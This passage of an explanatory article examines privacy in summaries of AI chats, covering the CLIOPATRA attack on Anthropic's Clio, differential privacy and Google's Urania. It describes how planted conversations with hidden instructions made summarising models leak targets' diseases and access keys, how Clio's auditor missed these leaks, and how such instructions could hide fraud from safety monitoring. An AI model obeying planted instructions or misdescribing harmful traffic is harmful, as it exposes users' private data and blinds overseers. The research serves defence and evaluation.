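The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real chats from a public collection and 100 synthetic targets, one at a time. When Claude models ran the system, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a guess based on the known details alone. With three other families of models, the attacker was right for between 42% and 81% of targets.

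The 39% includes guesses the attacker made when no description helped. A simpler version of the attack answered only when a matching description named a disease. With Claude models, it answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time.

The attack gets harder as the number of conversations grows, because planted conversations are less likely to end up with the target. With five known symptoms and Claude models, the version of the attack that didn't guess exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The attack can also extract other secrets. In a test on coding chats, it recovered 56% of access keys, although those chats had asked the model to reproduce the key exactly.

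Across the four families of models, Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's auditor 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease. It marked none as a violation and gave more than half the top grade for privacy. Its explanations pointed out that the descriptions contained no names or locations. This focus on names and locations is the weakness that the auditor's original test could have missed.

Anthropic considers it possible to plant conversations, but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes a study's time window only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that attackers already send Claude millions of messages.

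An example suggests that sampling is the better defence. Suppose the invented service publishes a study of 250,000 conversations from a month's 60 million, or one in 240. An attacker would have to plant about 11,800 conversations for 49 of them to enter the sample. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba sent that many messages every six minutes at their peak. But the target's conversation has only a 1 in 240 chance of entering the sample, however many conversations the attacker plants. If the attack then succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of exposing a particular conversation is about 1 in 12,000.

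A safety system that summarises all traffic doesn't have this protection, though outsiders don't normally see its results. The greater danger for such a system may be that hidden instructions make the summarising model describe a fraud campaign as homework help. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate manipulation could let harmful behaviour escape detection by Clio.

### Differential privacy

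Differential privacy replaces the judgement of a model with a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the results. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance and can be zero. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including one record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. This limit holds whatever an attacker already knows, even if the attacker planted every other record.

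Suppose the invented service reports how many accounts its judge flagged for fraud each day. One account can change that count by at most one. The service can therefore meet the definition with an ε of 0.1 by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε, or 10. On 95% of days, the random number is between −30 and 30:

| Flagged accounts | Published count on 95% of days |
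|---|---|
| 0 | −30 to 30 |
| 5 | −25 to 35 |
| 5,000 | 4,970 to 5,030 |

The noise hides a group of 5 but changes the count for a group of 5,000 by less than 1%. With an ε of 1, the noise would usually be between −3 and 3, and the group of 5 would often be noticeable.

The privacy loss adds up over time. An account that could appear in 30 daily reports, each with an ε of 0.1, has a total ε of 3. Its presence could then make a particular series of reports up to 20 times as likely.

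### Urania

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. The system groups conversations with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that fall below a threshold. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, then gives the most common keywords to another model. That model writes the group's description without seeing any conversation, so an instruction hidden in a chat can't reach it.

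Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version for comparison and ran both systems on the same public chats. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found, and asked a language model which summaries it preferred. In the next table, ε is the sum of the amounts that Urania spends on each step:

| Total ε | Topics also found | Judge preferred Urania |
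|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

At its strictest privacy setting, Urania lost 92% of the topics, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Yet even an ε of 5 allows one conversation to make a result about 148 times as likely, so the formal privacy guarantee is still weak.

The judge's preference for Urania is not very reassuring, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored their summaries separately from 1 to 5. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The simplified Clio put this under Russian language support, but Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" wasn't on its keyword list. A safety dashboard could miss a new drug or scam in the same way.

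Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell from the summaries if a sensitive conversation was in the data. The attacker's AUC was 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only 200 runs, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

CLIOPATRA is a tougher test. With Claude models, the diseases the attack extracted were correct 100% of the time against Clio, 65% against Urania with an ε of 50, and 48% against Urania with an ε of 25. With Qwen models, they were still correct every time against Urania with an ε of 50. Annamalai and colleagues chose these high ε values for the comparison and warn that they would probably give inadequate protection in practice.

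Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, not everything one person has written. If an account on the invented service has 60 conversations in a month, an ε of 5 per conversation can add up to 300 for the account. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

Google has continued to develop the approach. A paper on image generation, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), uses Urania as one of its methods and claims that the summaries won't contain personal data even if the keywords do. This claim is stronger than the formula supports, since the formula only limits how much one conversation can change the odds.

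*SHIP* (2026) compares five differentially private methods, including Urania, and notes that earlier work mostly releases each attribute separately. This limits safety monitoring because one table of noisy counts by topic and another by language can't show that fraud is rising only in Polish-language conversations.

### Could totals replace reading conversations?

Totals work well for finding a large campaign. Suppose 5,000 accounts on the invented service start sending scam requests, and the service publishes noisy counts for 5,000 topics, with an ε of 0.1 and each account counted under only one topic. If an alarm goes off when a count is 100 above its usual level, noise alone would trigger it about once every nine days. The campaign would be obvious, as would one with 400 accounts, but one with 29 would go unnoticed.

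The company could respond to the alarm without identifying anyone, for example by making the filter stricter on that topic. To suspend the accounts, it would have to identify them. It would also have to read some of the requests, because a fraud-awareness course could produce the same rise. Totals can therefore replace random reading for discovering the campaign, but the company would still have to read some requests to confirm it.

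The published counts are little help in detecting a single dangerous user. If the fraud alarm goes off on 1% of days when a particular account is not in the data, the formula limits the chance to 1.105% when it is. This limit applies to every alarm rule that uses only the published count. The company could raise ε until one account made a visible difference, but anyone else who saw the counts could then learn about that account too.

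Finding such a user requires checking individual conversations, as OpenAI's automated check did when it flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's posts. If OpenAI had kept only noisy totals, its staff could not have identified the shooter's account, banned it or debated the case.
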